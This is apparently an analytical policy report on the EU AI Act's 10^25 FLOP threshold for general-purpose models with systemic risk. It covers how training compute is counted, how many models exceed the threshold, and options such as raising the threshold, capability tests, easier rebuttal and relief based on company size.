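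Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made a more specific case in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they argue that the newest models have dangerous cyberattack abilities, and that the Commission should use its full range of powers, up to fines and withdrawal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much compute a company used. They think these measures would also benefit European companies.

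Their last claim makes some sense, because most European firms buy models and build products on them. Several of the firms Hacker and colleagues interviewed worried that responsibilities were unclear and that liability would pass down the chain to them. If lighter rules lead a developer to skip testing its model for dangerous abilities, the firms that build on it must either test it themselves, with less access and less expertise, or take the risk.

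Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who has warned for years about the risks of advanced AI, was also among the experts who supported revising the threshold in 2025 and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption, according to Bertuzzi. These experts and the governments agree that a figure from 2023 should be reconsidered, but the governments mainly want to spare local firms, while the experts want the stricter tier to contain the models that are dangerous.

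### After the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face attack in July and Anthropic's disclosures at the end of that month changed the discussion in Brussels, which a year earlier had mostly been about burdens on companies. On 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier AI models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Virkkunen said in October that competition had become so fierce that companies might release insufficiently tested products.

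Some of the criticism now came from people who might have been expected to want lighter rules. After the incidents, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Voss belongs to the CDU, which is also von der Leyen's party and is led by Chancellor Merz, whose government had asked for relief less than a year before.

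So far, the change in tone has not led to new law. A New York Times investigation from late September, based on more than 20 interviews and summarised by Uuk, found that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten the rules and feared economic and geopolitical damage if other countries did not follow. The Commission has put more effort into international agreements. It backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for a body to monitor AI safety, and in November it renewed its push for a global pact after the US midterm elections. France and Germany do not seem to have withdrawn their requests.

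The incidents are weak evidence about where to set the threshold. They involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic that probably took so much compute to train that they would stay in the stricter tier even if the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP. The incidents therefore do not show that a European model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP needs the same supervision. A new threshold also would not settle the dispute over whether the Act covers tests done before a model is released.

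They do count against weakening the Article 55 duties themselves, because those duties cover evaluation, security and incident reporting, which the Commission has been asking the companies about since August. They also make the AI Office's staff shortage more serious. Virkkunen said the most advanced models are getting harder to assess and evaluators need more expertise and time. A few difficult cases could therefore occupy most of the evaluation unit. That strengthens the case for sparing the Office routine work on weaker models, provided the EU can identify them.

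Raising the threshold has become politically harder for ministers. In 2025, they could present it as a technical correction within a popular campaign against red tape. After the summer of 2026, opponents can call it a retreat from supervising dangerous models, and a majority of Parliament's members could veto it. The AI Board expects to meet next in early March 2027, when France and Germany could find out how many other governments would still support them.

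## Does training compute pick out the right models?

The Commission can raise the 10^25 FLOP threshold only for technological reasons. The French and German requests therefore depend on whether it still separates the most capable models from the rest. Outsiders can check this only roughly, because developers calculate their own training compute and many keep the figures secret.

### How developers count

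A language model learns from text that a program has cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer runs the model forwards to predict what comes next, then backwards to work out how to adjust each parameter. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. This gives the standard estimate:

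training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers give this formula for large "dense" models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters, called the active parameters. For these models, the right input to the formula is the number of active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters but only 49 billion are active, using the total would overstate its compute about twentyfold.

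| Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below the threshold |
| 49 billion | 30 trillion | 8.8 × 10^24 | Below |
| 49 billion | 36 trillion | 1.06 × 10^25 | Above |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above |

The first and last rows correspond to two of Meta's Llama models. The middle rows show that a model's tier can depend on how many tokens it was trained on. A model with 49 billion active parameters crosses the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens. That amount is realistic, since two of the small models the Commission uses as examples were trained on 36 trillion. If the developer publishes the number of parameters but not the number of tokens, outsiders cannot tell which tier the model is in.

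In the second method, the developer calculates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached in practice. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Chips do low-precision arithmetic faster, so a developer that trains at low precision reaches the threshold sooner on the same hardware.

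Developers may estimate training compute with any method they judge accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still have followed the guidelines. Developers must make the estimate before the main training run starts and, if they expect to cross the threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks. Further training by the same developer counts towards the same model, even after release, so later updates can also move a model into the stricter tier.

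The general rule is to count all compute that adds to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and the generation of non-public synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion active parameters to write 10 trillion tokens of practice problems, then trains a new model on the best tenth. Writing the problems needs only forward passes, so it takes 2 FLOP × 400 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP. All of it counts, including the compute for the problems the developer threw away. If the new model's own training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, its total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it in the stricter tier.

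If the same developer published the practice problems, the 8 × 10^24 would no longer count and the model would be in the basic tier. The European Commission makes this exception because public synthetic text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. That makes sense for text a developer finds online, but not for text it generated itself. Developers can also leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, and training helper models that score the main model's answers.

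### How many models are above the threshold?

There is no official list, so the best count comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI training. As of mid-2025, when its list stops, it had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It thinks another 22 are below that threshold but cannot rule out that they are above it.

Epoch calls only nine of the 33 estimates high-precision. Another 14 are rougher and ten are speculative. Epoch based many of the rougher ones on test scores, using the relationship between scores and compute in models whose compute it knew. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

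The only EU developer on the list is Mistral, with Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25. Epoch based the first figure on training cost and chip rental prices, so a modest error in either would put that model in the basic tier. On this evidence, one or two European models had crossed the threshold by mid-2025.

Published counts disagree partly because people differ on what counts as one model. Epoch lists OpenAI's o1 separately from GPT-4o, although it thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on a model at least as good as GPT-4o. The Commission treats further training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so it might count one model where Epoch counts two. When Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months, Epoch's count had been in the thirties for almost a year.

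Far fewer models are known to exceed 10^26. Epoch AI's list has only two, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. Eight others on the list have no figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate summary, Epoch AI names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Larger ones may well exist, since several of xAI's competitors publish little about their compute.

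The number of models above the compute thresholds should grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch projected the size of the largest training run from spending on chips, chip prices and training times, and assumed that other models would trail it roughly as they have in the past. The forecast leaves out obscure models and counts each base model once, so the true number could be higher. Also in 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

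If Epoch's middle forecast is about right, a threshold of 10^26 in early 2027 would leave about 30 models in the stricter tier, roughly as many as had passed 10^25 by mid-2025. Raising the threshold once would therefore keep the number manageable for the AI Office for a few years at most, and the Commission would have to raise it again before 2030.

### Models that have fallen behind

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier when lawmakers chose it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, then the leading model, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times the threshold. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a model that barely crosses 10^25 is now far from the frontier in compute.

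The clearest examples are Inflection-2, from 2023, and Mistral Large, from early 2024. The American start-up Inflection says it used 10^25 FLOP to train Inflection-2, and Mistral Large took about the same. Neither is close to the best models of 2026. Epoch's list also includes OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, which generate video. These models can produce convincing fakes, but they are unlikely to help anyone break into a computer network, and risks such as hacking are a large part of the reason for the Article 55 duties.

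Under the Act, a model belongs in the stricter tier if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission says this does not refer to a fixed level, so the standard rises as the most advanced models improve, while the compute threshold stays the same. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would hardly meet the definition today, but the Act still presumes that it does.

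The developer of a model above the compute threshold can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. The developer must submit evidence such as test results, and the Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Arguing that safeguards make the model safe does not help, because the Commission is deciding whether the model needs them. The guidelines set no deadline for the Commission's answer, and the Article 55 duties apply while the developer waits. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, although it can still designate the model later.

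This procedure could spare a small European developer without any change to the threshold, if the Commission accepted such arguments for models just above 10^25. But the Act allows exceptions only "exceptionally", and the Commission does not appear to have published a decision on any. The procedure also suits new models better than old ones, because a developer makes its case when it notifies the Commission. The Act provides for a later reassessment only if the Commission designated the model, so it has no set procedure for a model that was at the frontier when its developer notified the Commission but has since fallen behind.

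### Capable models below the threshold

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which was built on V3 and came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. Epoch thinks training o1 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP. If so, R1 and o1 had similar results but were on different sides of the threshold, and the weaker rules applied to R1, which anyone could download.

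Algorithmic progress is part of the explanation. Better training methods and model designs get the same performance from less compute. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP after three years to match what once took 10^25. Given the plausible range, the reduction over those three years could be anywhere from sixfold to 150-fold. The study also measured how well models predict text rather than how dangerous they are.

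Epoch AI's test of its own estimates shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its scores were typical of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. A rule based on performance would have put it in the stricter tier. The gap is within the method's normal error, so this case is only an illustration.

Algorithmic progress is also an awkward argument for governments that want a higher threshold. Article 51(3) lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the number, but they can justify opposite changes. As computing gets cheaper, large training runs become common, and the threshold has to rise if the tier is to contain only the most advanced models. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so covering every model above a given level of danger requires a lower threshold. A model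 that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. The Act's definition favours covering only the most advanced models, but the harms that the Commission lists correspond more closely to a fixed level of danger.

#### Distillation and later training

In distillation, a large "teacher" model helps train a smaller "student", for example by generating answers for the student to imitate. The student can get close to the teacher's performance with a fraction of the compute, especially on narrow tasks. Suppose the teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train, and the student has 20 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total also includes the compute used to generate any non-public answers, but not the 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher.

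Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, point out that a distilled student model may inherit its teacher's risks while its own compute stays below the threshold. They wrote for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input. In their reading of the guidelines, a student made by the teacher's own developer counts as part of the teacher's life cycle and shares its tier, while a student made by another company does not. The guidelines are less definite than that. If the reading is right, OpenAI's o4-mini could be in the stricter tier even though Epoch thinks it took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, while a competitor's copy would not be.

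A company that modifies someone else's model has similar leeway. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's interpretation, a company could therefore use 10^25 FLOP to train that model to find and exploit software flaws without becoming a provider.

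#### Compute spent on answers

Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have also improved results by letting models reason at length before they answer. A model with 49 billion active parameters uses about 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and about 10^16 if it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Its training compute is the same in both cases. Epoch did not estimate o1's training compute from its test scores because the scores depend partly on how long the model reasons.

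Epoch researchers concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, although GPT-5 was clearly more capable. OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller base model and put more effort into the later stages of training. The present threshold probably still covers both models. A threshold of 10^26 might not, and could cover GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. The researchers expected the next generation to take more compute again, so the reversal may have been temporary.

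Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object more broadly in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the threshold can overlook smaller AI systems deeply embedded in critical infrastructure and catch large models that few people rely on. Discrimination, manipulation and false information can also spread widely through models far from the frontier. They are right that compute is a poor guide to such harms, but a perfect measure of capability would miss them too, because the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. Their objection is mainly to that definition, and changing it would take new legislation.

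### Designation of individual models

The Act's answer to models that the threshold misses is designation. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, having regard to seven criteria in Annex XIII:

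- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or a substitute such as the cost, duration or energy use of the training;
- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as one example;
- test results, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high from 10,000 registered business users;
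- the number of registered end users.

The first three criteria measure what went into the model, so they have much the same weakness as the threshold. The test results are the most useful criterion for a model like DeepSeek-R1. The last two take into account that a model can be dangerous partly because so many people and companies depend on it, which partly answers the objection about embedded systems.

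The Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below the compute threshold, which in principle covers most of the gaps. But it first has to learn that a model is a problem, and developers below the threshold have no duty to notify it. It then has to gather evidence and reach a decision that can survive a challenge in court. The stricter duties start only when the developer is told of the decision, and by then the model may have been on the market for months. If the weights are public, people will already have copies that nobody can recall. The Commission does not appear to have used this power yet.

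### The case of ESM3

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines how widely designation can apply. ESM3 is a family of three models from the American company EvolutionaryScale that design and analyse proteins. A user gives the model part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Scientists can use this to develop vaccines and medicines, but someone could also use it to design a harmful protein.

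The researchers divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, building, learning from tests and weaponisation. They say that these judgements are subjective and that they did not test them experimentally. Other researchers doubt that today's biological models add much to the real risk, because an attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

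Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 meaningfully. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and one criterion in its guidelines is that the model can generate language, images or video, whereas ESM3 generates protein sequences. The guidelines also list models of physical systems as an example of what the rules normally exclude. The researchers argue that the Commission could interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate ESM3, preferably while revising the guidelines. The Act offers some support for this, because Annex XIII mentions biological sequences and a recital suggests that models with at least a billion parameters show significant generality.

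The argument uses inconsistent numbers. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, because anyone can download it. They say it took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 771 billion tokens, but the standard formula gives only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for a model of that size trained once on that much data. Reaching 1.07 × 10^24 would take about 165 passes through the data. The figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, which would need only two or three passes.

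The downloadable version's training compute, 6.5 × 10^21 operations, is also below 10^23, the Commission's guide figure for a general-purpose model of any kind, so this version fails the compute test as well as the language test. The largest version passes the compute test, but it is available only through EvolutionaryScale's own service, which filters requests for safety. The legal case for treating the largest version as a general-purpose model is therefore stronger, even though it is harder to misuse than the downloadable one.

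The Commission could still designate either version, because the guidelines leave room for exceptions and do not bind the courts. But it would have to argue that performing a wide range of tasks within protein science makes a model general-purpose, and the developer could reasonably reply that this leaves the word "general" with little meaning. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous specialised model without calling it general-purpose, which would be slower but more convincing. They suggest using the EU's export controls or its planned biotechnology law as well. Changing the 10^25 threshold would affect ESM3 only if the Commission lowered it at least tenfold and the model counted as general-purpose.

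### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known defence of compute thresholds in 2024. As Meyers and colleagues summarise it, compute correlates with performance, developers can measure it objectively and early, and outsiders can verify it. (How well the EU could verify it is a separate problem.) Capability tests come later, cost more and depend on how hard the testers try. Heim and Koessler recommended using compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and accepted that it would become less useful if larger training runs stopped producing better models.

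Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued the opposite the same year. She expected thresholds like the EU's to fail to reduce risk, because she thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast. In her view, governments were also overestimating how well they could predict what a model of a given size could do. Cohere had an interest in the question because its models competed with larger ones, but her argument does not depend on that.

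Hooker has been right about the pace of change. Within about a year of her paper, DeepSeek-R1, long reasoning and GPT-5 weakened the link between training compute and capability. But developers have kept paying for larger training runs, which suggests that compute still matters. The filter still works well for a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is very likely to be among the most capable of its time. It is least reliable between about 3 × 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, the range that includes the models France and Germany want to spare.

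The Act also goes further than Heim and Koessler proposed. In their scheme, a model above the threshold would get a closer look, and the authorities would then decide what its developer had to do. Under the Act, the full Article 55 duties apply at once, and the developer has to argue that they shouldn't. A small company whose model is wrongly flagged therefore faces much more than a few tests. Meyers and colleagues infer that lawmakers were mainly worried about missing dangerous models, since the Commission can add a model to the tier more easily than a developer can have one removed.

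A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more models. At 10^26, Inflection-2 and both Mistral models would leave the stricter tier. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would leave too, and GPT-5 might. If any model that left the tier turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to designate it individually.

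## How could the rules be changed for smaller frontier models?

France has asked most directly for a higher threshold, but the EU could ease the rules for smaller frontier models in at least five other ways. It could tie the threshold to the largest training runs, test what models can do, make the presumption easier to contest, exempt small companies, or keep the stricter tier but lighten its duties. Some of these changes would help smaller models and others would help smaller companies, and the two groups overlap less than one would expect from the debate.

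Five invented models, all close to real ones, are useful for comparing the options:

- a leading closed American model, trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP;
- a European open-weight model, trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP by a company with 200 employees and €60 million in annual revenue;
- a Chinese open-weight model near the frontier, trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP;
- a small model, trained with 10^24 FLOP, that another company distilled from a frontier model;
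- a biology model, trained with 10^24 FLOP, that designs proteins but cannot write a sentence.

The American, European and Chinese models are all in the stricter tier today. The distilled model is in the basic tier unless the Commission designates it for the stricter one. The biology model is probably outside the model rules, because it does not count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines.

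### A higher fixed threshold

The simplest change is to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. The Commission could do this by delegated act, and developers could still work out their tier before they start training. Industry has also asked for this change. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned 2025 paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called for it to take effect before the model duties began that August. It argued that 10^25 covers less capable models than lawmakers intended. Some of its other requests concern platforms that host other companies' models, which suggests that it came from a large cloud company rather than a European start-up.

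Large foreign companies have good reason to want this change. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models above the threshold, 23 of them with estimates between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Those 23 would have fallen below a threshold of 10^26, and all but Mistral's two came from developers outside the EU. The EU would have difficulty limiting the relief to companies based in Europe, because its World Trade Organization commitments restrict discrimination against foreign suppliers.

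Supporters can fairly reply that the relief is worth more to a small developer. If the Article 55 duties cost €2 million a year, Google would barely notice the saving, but for the European company with €60 million in revenue, it would be about 3% of revenue. However, the EU would also lose information about the models it exempts, most of which would be foreign.

A smaller increase would limit that loss. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have removed both Mistral models on Epoch's list from the stricter tier but kept Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, in it. However, the next Mistral model could easily exceed that threshold, and the governments would then be asking the EU for another increase.

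### A threshold that moves

The EU could avoid repeated negotiations by defining the threshold as a share of the largest known training run. The threshold would then rise as developers train larger models, and models that had fallen far behind the largest would leave the tier without a new decision.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models fairly steady. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that the number of models above any fixed threshold would grow quickly. But they expected 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 to use at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest run. Even the AI Office's small evaluation unit could follow that many.

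The share chosen greatly affects which models stay in the tier. A threshold of a tenth of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be 5 × 10^25, which would release both the European and the Chinese example. In 2023 the threshold was about half the compute of GPT-4, then the leading model. Half of Grok 4's compute would put the threshold at 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and only two of the models for which Epoch has published estimates, both from xAI, would remain in the tier.

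A moving threshold also depends on figures that companies keep secret. If xAI publishes a very large compute figure and its competitors publish nothing, xAI in effect sets the threshold for everyone. The AI Office has more information than outsiders, because developers above the threshold must notify it and document their compute, but it could not easily publish the largest figure without revealing a trade secret. If it kept the figure secret, smaller developers would have to accept a threshold they could not check.

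They would also find it harder to plan. With compute growing about fivefold a year, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would reach 2.5 × 10^26 a year later, unless growth slowed. A company that starts training in March needs to know which threshold will apply when it releases the model in November. The Commission could solve this by announcing one threshold each year and applying it to every run that starts that year.

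A delegated act probably could not put a formula into the Act, because the number would then change without giving Parliament and the Council their chance to object. Regular delegated acts would be safer, though each would need its own three-month objection period. California takes a similar approach in SB 53, its law on frontier models, which has applied since January 2026. Starting in 2027, the state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

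The Federation of German Industries (BDI, 2026) asked for thresholds that are "more flexible and based on actual risk". A moving threshold would be more flexible, but it would still be based on compute. A rule based on risk would need some way to test models.

### Capability tests

The Act already defines the stricter tier by what models can do, and compute only creates a presumption. Under Article 51, capabilities should be judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The same paragraph that lets the Commission change the compute threshold by delegated act also lets it add benchmarks. Germany's request for criteria beyond compute might therefore not need new legislation, provided the tests worked alongside the threshold, but abolishing the compute presumption probably would.

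Benchmarks would also help developers carry out a duty they already have. The European Commission's summary of Article 52 says that developers must notify it when a model reaches either the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities. A developer may therefore have to notify the Commission about a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. But there is no official test for high-impact capabilities, so in practice only the compute figure triggers notification.

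The effect would depend on how tests and compute are combined. If tests replaced compute, the European example would probably leave the tier, while the Chinese one would probably stay because its capabilities are close to the frontier. The distilled model might enter the tier if it had kept enough of its teacher model's capabilities. If the stricter duties applied to any model that met either criterion, no developer would be freed from them, and some developers of models below 10^25 FLOP would become subject to them.

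The unsigned industry paper's preferred option is to make the tests an optional alternative. Developers with weak models above 10^25 FLOP would then take the tests to escape the rules, but developers with strong models below 10^25 would have no reason to take them. The EU would stop covering weak models by mistake, but it would still miss the strong models it misses now.

The same paper concedes that the main problem with relying on tests alone is legal uncertainty. Models reach top scores on many benchmarks soon after the benchmarks are released, so a test that distinguishes the leading models this year may not do so next year. There is also no standard testing method, and results can vary with the instructions and tools the testers give the model. A developer that benefits from a low score has little reason to help its model perform well.

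The EU has people who could write the tests. The Act tasks the scientific panel with advising on the classification of systemic-risk models and helping to develop evaluation methods and benchmarks. In 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published reports by outside experts on sorting models by capability and on market reach as a sign of systemic risk. The Commission has not turned any of this work into official benchmarks.

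Meyers and colleagues expect the compute threshold to become less important as the AI Office gains experience. They compare it with EU merger control, where companies must notify deals above certain turnover thresholds. Those thresholds remain useful because merging companies come from the whole economy and no authority could look at every deal. But so few companies train very large AI models that the Office can get to know each of them, so the compute threshold saves it less work every year.

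They also mention the number of users as a simple threshold that does not depend on technology. It is easy to measure and hard to manipulate, and risk grows with the number of people exposed. The threshold makes sense for models that might deceive people or spread false information. It works badly for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because one user is enough to cause harm and the model has no users on the day it is released. Developers of open-weight models often cannot count their users, since people run the downloaded files on their own machines.

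### Easier rebuttal

The Act already has the rebuttal mechanism that Yoshua Bengio and other experts wanted in 2025, so they were presumably complaining that it is hard to use. Under Article 52, as published by the Future of Life Institute, a developer presents its arguments "with its notification".

That is usually too early, because the most convincing evidence would be test results, and there is often no finished model to test when a developer notifies the Commission. The developer can submit forecasts based on its smaller models, but the Commission has good reason to distrust these forecasts.

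The Commission could improve the procedure through its guidelines:

- accept new evidence once the model is finished, as an addition to the original notification;
- say which results would normally be enough, such as scores clearly below those of models that led the field a year earlier;
- set itself a deadline, for example 60 days;
- publish its decisions without the trade secrets, so that other developers can see what worked.

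Other improvements, such as deleting the word "exceptionally" from Article 52, would need legislation rather than guidelines. Parliament and the Council could also extend the right to a later reassessment, which now covers only designated models, to models that entered the tier through the compute presumption. Developers of ageing models would then have a regular way to leave the tier.

This is the most precise of the options that use compute, and it would not require anyone to agree on a new number. The European company could leave the tier by showing that its model is far behind the frontier. The American company could not, and the Chinese one probably couldn't either.

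The drawback is more work for both developers and the AI Office. A developer of 50 people would need tests and probably lawyers to be exempted from duties that are themselves largely tests, so the saving would come only in later years. Google could easily file requests for its smaller models, and the AI Office would have to read them all. If 20 developers a year applied and each case took two officials one month each, the Office would need 40 person-months a year, or a little over three full-time staff. That is about a tenth of the evaluation unit as it stood in July 2026. These numbers are guesses, but the task seems manageable if the rules for evidence are clear.

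### Company size

The EU generally helps small companies by giving them lighter rules, and the AI omnibus extended this approach to small mid-caps. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover. ACT, a trade association for small technology firms, had asked for the change.

The European Union gave small mid-caps the following:

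- a simplified form for the technical documentation of high-risk systems, which the bodies that check such systems must accept;
- a quality management system in proportion to their size, also for high-risk systems;
- priority access to a planned AI Office "sandbox", a supervised environment for testing new systems before release;
- lower maximum fines for most breaches, though not for using AI in ways the Act bans;
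- consideration of their needs when authorities give guidance, write guidelines or set penalties.

None of this changes the duties of model providers. The omnibus's only amendment to the chapter on general-purpose models concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice. Small mid-caps might benefit indirectly, because the Commission must now pay attention to them when it writes guidelines on applying the Act, presumably including the next version of its guidelines for model providers. A small developer that builds a chatbot on its own model could use the sandbox, but only for the chatbot.

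The difference is largest for fines. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that small mid-caps face the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. That is right for most breaches of the rules for AI systems, but not for breaches of the model rules, because those fines are set in a separate article that the omnibus did not change. A small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover now faces a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or €3 million, for breaching the high-risk rules, but still faces up to €15 million for breaching the model rules. Parliament and the Council could remove this difference without weakening any safety duty.

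Supporters of relief based on size argue that growth should not bring a sudden jump in costs. The German AI Association (2026) calls this jump the "cliff effect" and says that a funding round or a period of fast hiring can push a company over the limit "overnight". This is somewhat overstated, because under the EU definition a company normally loses its status as a small or medium-sized enterprise only after exceeding the limits for two accounting years in a row. But two years is still a short time to build a compliance department, and the association is right that AI companies can grow unusually fast.

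Applying the same idea to Article 55 would mean exempting small companies from all or part of the stricter tier. The most relevant example is California's SB 53, which covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. All covered developers must publish basic information when they release a new frontier model, and they must report critical safety incidents. Only "large" developers, whose annual revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeds $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

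Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue test. Revenue is convenient for legislatures because companies already calculate it and auditors check it. Counting affiliates' revenue also stops a large group from qualifying as small by placing its model in a small subsidiary. California's revenue threshold is well above the EU's. A developer with €300 million in revenue would be too big for the EU's small mid-cap relief but would count as small in California. California would not regulate the European example at all, since its compute is below 10^26.

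Revenue and staff numbers, however, are a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI reportedly took in about $28 million in 2022 and had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023, a few months before it released GPT-4. Under a $500 million revenue test, OpenAI would have counted as small even though it had developed the most capable model in the world. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reportedly raised $2 billion in 2025 without selling anything. DeepSeek had roughly 200 employees when it released R1.

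Rules based on company size would also not reliably favour European companies. DeepSeek might qualify if only staff numbers counted, while Mistral may already have outgrown the small mid-cap limits. A full exemption would give every well-funded start-up in the world a few years without Article 55 duties, possibly when it has the fewest safety staff.

### The same tier with lighter duties

The EU could instead keep small companies in the stricter tier but require less of them. This would be a good answer to the objection that a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A company of 100 people cannot do everything Google does, but it can test whether its model helps a beginner make a nerve agent. Scaled duties would keep that test, along with tests for cyberattacks and loss of control, and reduce the paperwork. A developer might write shorter reports, use templates and update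 its documents less often. Public testers, from the AI Office or a national institute such as France's INESIA, could do part of the evaluation.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) already lets small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps comply in simplified ways, which may include exemptions from some reporting. It covered small mid-caps a year before the omnibus added them to the Act. The legal basis is Article 56, which requires reporting commitments to reflect differences in the signatories' size and capacity. Small signatories can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

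#### Models "similarly safe or safer"

The Code's other form of relief depends on the model, so companies of any size can use it. A developer may compare its new model with a reference model and treat the new one as "similarly safe or safer". It makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, broadly as follows:

1. The developer chooses a reference model that has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or that was on the market before the Code appeared.
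2. It must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
3. It looks for new ways in which its model could cause the harm in question, and must not find any that differ materially.
4. It runs benchmarks, on which the new model must not score higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences.
5. It must know of no other difference that would increase the risk.

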